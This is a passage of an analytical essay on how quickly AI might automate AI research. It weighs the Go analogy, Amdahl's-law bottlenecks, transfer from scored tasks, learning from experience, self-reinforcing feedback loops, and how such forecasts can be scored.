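Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The second is the median answer from 130 research employees, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The third estimate comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

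The three figures don't necessarily conflict, because speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole by less. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making two-thirds of the work four times as fast makes the whole only twice as fast. Even if that part took no time, the whole would be only three times as fast. Anthropic has already met one such limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Choosing research questions could become another limit if AI doesn't get better at it, and so could waiting for training runs.

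In early September, OpenAI published an update on its effort to automate research (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). In the update, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. This definition leaves out the part of research that agents did badly in the shadow evaluation.

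OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing these models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution.

In October 2026 METR was given extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up research there, the only close look outsiders have had inside an AI laboratory. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. As a result, readers can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both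 organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. Even full access to a laboratory's data may therefore not be enough to determine how much faster its research has become.

### Whether the gap is closing

| Measure | Scorer | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | timer and correctness checks | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Reproducing published papers | automatic comparison | about 20%, 2024 | near the ceiling, fifteen months later |
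| Open-ended coding sessions | a Claude model | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Improving on a researcher's poor choice | a Claude model | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI leads | Claude models | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Answering an unpublished research question | the question's authors | – | two papers rejected, mid-2026 |

Results from any one time fit the objection to the Go comparison. In mid-2026 the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas when a program scored them, but failed to produce a publishable paper when people judged the work. The conditions in the first comparison favored the agents, which could try repeatedly while the researchers had eight hours and one attempt. The conditions in the second favored the people, who had spent months while the agents had six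 days. These differences explain some of the gap between the two results, but neither study shows how much.

Something other than missing scores could also have caused the failures. The agents forgot instructions, misjudged how long things would take and wrote papers over the conference's page limit, which they could have checked themselves. Agents might have these problems on any long project. The automated alignment researchers also worked for days, but each new attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of earlier results and a leaderboard to consult. Giving agents the same long project with and without an automatic score would help separate the two explanations.

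It is harder still to say whether the gap is changing. The table has only one judgement by independent experts, and there is no earlier result to compare it with. Pilot runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off produced worse papers, so more thinking helps, but this compares two ways of using one model and is little evidence of progress between models. The measures in the middle of the table suggest that judgement is improving too, although Claude models graded all of them. There is also no common unit for comparing a 17-fold rise in code speed with 13 more points on a test of research choices. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models, which could begin to show a trend.

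Even then, the answer will depend on what counts as open-ended. Anthropic calls the project on weak supervisors open-ended because the agents designed their own experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list the same project among automatically scored tasks because the agents could see from a score whether each experiment had helped. Whenever researchers find a way to score a question, they can move it into the scored group. The remaining questions will tend to be the ones AI handles worst, so the measured gap between the two groups could stay wide even as AI takes over more of the research.

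## Whether a slow crossing follows, and whether it would last

By mid-2026, AI agents could beat experienced researchers on problems scored by a program, but the papers they wrote on open questions failed review. Many critics of the Go comparison conclude that AI will cross the human range in research slowly. Others accept that AI is weak on open questions but expect the weakness to disappear soon. According to Transformer, the two sides disagree far more about when AI will master research than about whether it will. One side expects the remaining breakthroughs within months of AI taking over the work, while the other expects them to take five years, twenty, or longer.

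### The slow view as an argument

The slow view has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Go programs went from professional level to beyond the best player in about two years because Go had a cheap simulator, exact scoring and unlimited self-generated games.
2. Open-ended research has none of these.
3. Substitutes, such as practice environments and trained judges, take years to build.
4. Therefore AI will cross the human range in research slowly.

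Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in 2025 that the AI systems that most exceeded human ability had trained in environments containing everything relevant to the task, and that AlphaGo was the perfect example. He wrote that AI research is not a closed system of this kind. He granted that some parts of it are, such as lowering a model's training error or feeding it text faster, but he didn't think those parts were limiting progress.

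Tom Reed and Dwarkesh Patel are the main defenders of the claim that substitutes arrive slowly. Reed points to knowledge that experts have never written down and expects the delays to add several years. Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field and skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a precedent. Safety limited each round of practice for those cars, but that limit applies only weakly to experiments on computers.

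All three premises are open to challenge. Chess and draughts also met the three conditions, yet programs took decades to master them. Programs mastered ImageNet and *Jeopardy!* quickly without a simulator. Parts of AI research have exact scoring and short trials. Reed's estimate of several years for the substitutes is an informed guess about an industry that already spends billions of dollars a year on outside data.

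The argument's last step is its weakest. If all three premises are true, AI systems can't learn research the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, but they might still learn it quickly some other way. Language models learned to write fluent prose and working code by predicting human text, a method that a list of Go's advantages would not have suggested. The conclusion that the crossing will be slow also requires every other method to be slow, and critics seldom argue for that directly.

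"Slowly" is also too vague without a number. Reed expects bottlenecks to add several years to a takeoff that others think would take less than a year. Go programs took about that long to get from professional level to surpassing the champion, and chess programs took much longer, roughly sixteen years, although these periods aren't strictly comparable. A forecaster who expects twenty years is making a very different claim from Reed's, even if both call it slow.

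### What partial automation does to the whole

Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI research becomes 2, then 4, then 100 and finally 1,000 times as productive as it was in 2025. He objected that gains of this size require coding and computing efficiency to be the only things that limit research. Amdahl's law shows how much the rest matters. If a share f of research runs 100 times faster and people do the remainder at their usual speed, the whole speeds up by:

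S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

Suppose a laboratory has ten years of research to do and AI takes over 80% of it. Those eight years of work shrink to about one month, but the other two years remain, so the research takes about 25 months.

| Share that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Time for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5 years |
| 80% | 4.8 | 25 months |
| 95% | 16.8 | 7 months |
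| 99% | 50 | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 100 | 5 weeks |

Automating the first 80% makes research less than five times as fast, while automating the last 5% raises the speed-up from 16.8 to 100. Sceptics can point to the modest gains from impressive automation at the top of the table, and their opponents to the large gains from a small further advance at the bottom. The opponents can add that a laboratory at 80% might look disappointing shortly before it sped up sharply. The formula doesn't settle which side is right, because it doesn't include how long AI would need to get from 80% to 99%, whether one year or thirty.

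Making the automated part of the work faster is of little use. With 80% of the work automated, even infinitely fast AI would make the whole only five times faster. Further progress depends on automating more of the rest, which is likely to be the work AI does worst.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Research needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. A laboratory that used extra thinking to choose better experiments, and so ran fewer of them, would do better than the formula predicts.
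- The share is a share of working time. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research can't simply replace f, because people still supervise that work and the estimate doesn't measure how much time it saves.
- AI can take over the remainder at all. If training runs fill 10% of the schedule and nobody can shorten them, research never becomes more than ten times as fast, however good the AI's judgement.
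- The speed-up happens once. The formula leaves out the possibility that faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again.

### Transfer from quickly checked tasks

AI might acquire the remaining skills without training on them directly, if what it learns on scored problems carries over. Eric Jang expects it to, citing DeepMind's move from games to language models, but Patel doubts it. Jang conceded in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Building AlphaGo from scratch* that "the jury's still out", since Google started late on language models but may have used the time well by developing its own chips. He added that even people, with all the evidence now available, find it hard to tell which research strategy would have been best. A training program would have the same trouble scoring such decisions.

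Jang's project shows which skills would have to transfer. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. When he described the graph he wanted, the models could run the experiments, draw it and suggest explanations. They could also notice that one layer of a network was barely learning and rewrite the code to fix it. But they didn't reconsider a line of work when it wasn't producing results. Jang often had to catch faults in the computing setup himself by asking Claude the right question, and Claude could then find the cause. He acknowledged that larger models might simply solve these problems.

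Jang's proposal to train AI systems to do research by having them build Go programs might also give them a reason to make discoveries as large as deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which a strong Go program probably required. But deep learning took decades to prove itself, and Jang said that for much of that time a committee would have rejected the idea at every step. He called designing earlier feedback for such ideas a tough open question and said he had no answer.

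A start-up called Inherent is trying something more modest. Import AI (2026) describes its system, Faraday, in which a fairly small language model directs larger commercial models in scientific work. To train and test it, the company built a dataset called Replica from research papers with key graphs or results removed. The system has to run experiments to fill the gaps. The missing result serves as an answer key, so Replica could teach a system to design informative experiments. It is less suited to teaching which questions deserve an experiment, because researchers had already chosen each paper's question and it had led to a publishable result.

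The best objection to transfer is that it should already be visible. AI companies train their leading models heavily on code and mathematics, yet Claude Opus 4.8 abandoned promising lines of research too early when it had no score to guide it. Lambert thought earlier models also improved where laboratories concentrated their efforts and generalised only sometimes. He gave one example of transfer from his own work on the model Tülu 3, where a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics. He called it "a lucky find", which suggests that transfer happens but that researchers can't yet count on it.

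Repeating the shadow evaluation with newer models could test this route. If several generations of models kept improving on scored research while reviewers kept rejecting their open-ended work for the same reasons, that would be strong evidence against transfer. A better result would support transfer only if the developers had not trained their models on that kind of evaluation.

### A learner that needs less practice

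A more efficient learner would need fewer trials, so the shortage of them would matter less. Tom Davidson expects such a learner fairly soon. In the sequence he expects, as described in Transformer, AI first automates its own software research, then discovers how to learn as efficiently as a person. It uses that method to learn other fields mostly from artificial data, with a small amount of human data to confirm that the method works. Davidson argues that a system that quickly learned law, computer games and drug discovery would probably have a general method of learning and wouldn't have to start again in each field.

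People already learn efficiently, as teenagers do when they learn to drive in about 20 hours. This shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon machines will achieve it. Birds, for example, showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The 20 hours also exaggerate the gap between people and machines, because they follow at least fifteen years of seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped over a much longer period.

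Reed's objection is harder to answer. He thinks even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at inventing a new paradigm. If so, AI would need this ability to create the efficient learner, but it was supposed to gain the ability by learning efficiently. Human researchers could still make the discovery, but at their own pace.

It is also unclear how much past progress came from better learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views. One study finds that most improvements in algorithms helped models get more from the same data, which would make data less of a limit in future. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the apparent progress in algorithms was progress in data, such as better filtering of text and more material for later stages of training. AI could take over some of the work people do to improve data too, since it can already help filter text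 and write exercises.

Even an ideal learner has to wait for results that don't exist yet. Transformer gives the example of anti-ageing medicines, where an AI might wait 60 years to find out which ones work. AI research has no experiments that long, so efficient learning would speed up AI research more than medicine.

A suitable measurement would be the number of attempts a model needs to reach a fixed standard on a kind of task absent from its training. If that number stayed flat over several generations of models while companies bought more and more expert-made training material, the case for a quick rise in efficiency would be weak. Scores on familiar tasks are a poor substitute, because a model can improve them simply by practicing more.

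### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose replacing most human data with experience. Their essay "The Era of Experience" divides recent AI into three periods, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, GPT-3 began the era of human data, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, began the era of experience in 2024.

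They use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. VentureBeat quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting years, instead of separate conversations. It would act and observe in the world directly, as well as through dialogue. Its rewards would come from the results of its actions in the world, not from people's advance judgement of them. It would also plan and reason from its own experience. In AI research, this could mean learning from the measured results of training runs, whereas a rubric-trained model learns from a grader's opinion of a plan.

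Such agents would rely on learned simulators, or world models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent, since it became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo without training on human games.

Silver left DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported that its new staff included three of Silver's colleagues from the AlphaStar project. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will try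 to automate some of its own research.

The company has money and experienced people, but FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from it. It also noted that the company's main computing cluster had started running only in June 2026. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, with a range from February 2027 to June 2030.

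| First headline result | FutureSearch's probability |
|---|---|
| Games or simulated environments | 33% |
| Nothing by the end of 2028 | 23% |
| Mathematics | 18% |
| Software agents | 10% |
| Robotics | 5% |

The two most likely kinds of result would come from fields that resemble Go, which would limit their value as evidence. AlphaProof has the same limitation, because its proof checker is a perfect simulator and an exact scorer. It shows that learning from experience works under those conditions, which critics of the Go comparison already accept. A result in biology or in the design of new AI systems would be much stronger evidence about research in general.

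Sutton himself raises a strong objection to a fast version of this route. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a separate company, Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always an approximation and needs continual updating. They call the use of artificial data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent has to get much of its experience from the world itself, where it can't speed events up.

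AI research happens largely on computing clusters, so agents can collect experience more easily than in medicine or driving. But each large training run still takes weeks and costs a great deal of money, and an agent can't do millions of them. Training on experience would be a much less appealing route if, by 2030, the end of FutureSearch's range, agents trained mainly that way led only in games, mathematics and other fields with exact scoring.

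### AI research that speeds itself up

The remaining route is feedback, in which AI improves the research that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could keep progress accelerating if people and computing power stopped growing. Their condition, in simplified notation, is:

g · u · k > 1

Here g is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is the reciprocal of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so g is set at 1. The term k is the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. It is estimated at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The term u is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point. With these values of g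 and k, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the 15% threshold mentioned earlier.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain over 16 points, which makes u equal to ln(4)/16, or 0.087, and the product 0.56. The loop therefore has a little over half the strength needed to sustain progress on its own, and progress would gradually slow if outside inputs stopped growing. Those inputs are still growing, so capabilities can still rise quickly.

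The margin is smaller than it looks, because the inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times. The table shows the product for the threefold figure they use and for the highest estimate, and for two estimates of how much AI has sped up research. In every case, research effort still triples each year.

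| Algorithmic progress per year | Research gain over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it pairs the fastest estimate of progress with the engineers' survey figure, which is probably too high. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, as the spread of coding agents suggests, every figure in the table would fall. But they expect u to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a loop too weak today could pass the threshold later.

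It could also pass the threshold briefly and fall back. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second. Overall efficiency A then depends on the two separate efficiencies as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. Raising A₂ tenfold, to 20, brings A to 1.82. Another tenfold rise brings A only to 1.98, and it can't pass 2 however much the second process improves. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, applied to algorithms instead of working time. Some processes also have natural ceilings. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models efficiently, and less in designing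 new kinds of network.

Feedback might also improve AI's ability at AI research more than its other abilities, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, including software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. They add that a narrow system could overcome this limitation if it discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

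An experiment by METR gives some idea of how quickly easy gains run out. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Participants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates to calculate that each further one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed, and cost roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four such gains. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. The task had an exact score and short trials, so the lack of either can't explain the result. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of other training code began from a program with far more room for improvement.

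Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers, including Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, have said that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Whether this limit lasts depends on how fast the robot's reach grows, which a single experiment can't measure.

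Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reached a more dramatic conclusion by considering AI that could do all the work of AI research. They argued that a company with such AI could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They then compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the research effort behind it. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed to run the best programs fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several fields, they found that efficiency probably grew faster than effort. That would let the feedback overcome the growing difficulty of new discoveries, even on a fixed stock of chips.

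Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of current AI, which helps with part of the work. Their result and Eth and Davidson's can both be right if feedback is weak now and becomes strong after full automation, a pattern consistent with the bottleneck table. But much of Eth and Davidson's case depends on reaching the bottom row of that table. They acknowledge that a fixed supply of chips limits experiments and that training a new model can take months. They reply that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute, so both could become steadily shorter. So far, laboratories have used such savings to train larger models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the best new algorithms work only at large scale, laboratories may have to keep enlarging their runs.

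Two members of the Cunningham team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say in a METR research note (2026) that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Political opposition could still prevent such an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026.

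A slowdown in the supply of chips would test how strong the feedback is. If AI progress slowed in proportion to the growth in computing power, even with much better AI researchers at work, the feedback would be weak. Controlled trials would also count against this route if they found that each new point of capability added no more to research productivity than the last. Surveys of staff can't settle this, because people judge their own productivity poorly.

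### Whether "temporary" can be refuted

Someone who says only that slow progress is temporary can't be proved wrong. If AI still does open-ended research badly in 2030, they can say the breakthrough may come in 2031. A sceptic can likewise protect the opposite view by no longer counting a task as open-ended research once AI masters it. Both views are testable only if their holders specify a date and a standard in advance.

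The current speed of AI progress is also weak evidence for or against self-reinforcing improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The model implies that AI development could pass this threshold before anyone saw an acceleration, and that progress could be rapid even below it. Measuring the feedback directly would provide stronger evidence.

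In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. Clark's forecast and those in the study concern different events, so they don't directly contradict each other.

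A missed deadline would be evidence against a forecast like Clark's, but would not refute it. Suppose a sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, compared with Clark's 60%. If the event happens by the deadline, the evidence favours Clark by 0.6 to 0.1, or 6 to 1; if it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. One missed deadline should move an undecided observer only moderately, but three independent ones with the same odds would favour the sceptic by about 11 to 1.

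This scoring works only if forecasters keep their old dates on record. After publishing the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo moved his expected dates later by a few years and then earlier by 11 months. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but each revision resets the deadline unless someone also scores the original. Sceptics who expect slow progress need to record dates too. A sceptic could, for example, name a year before which no agent will answer an unpublished research question well enough for the researchers who posed it to accept the paper.
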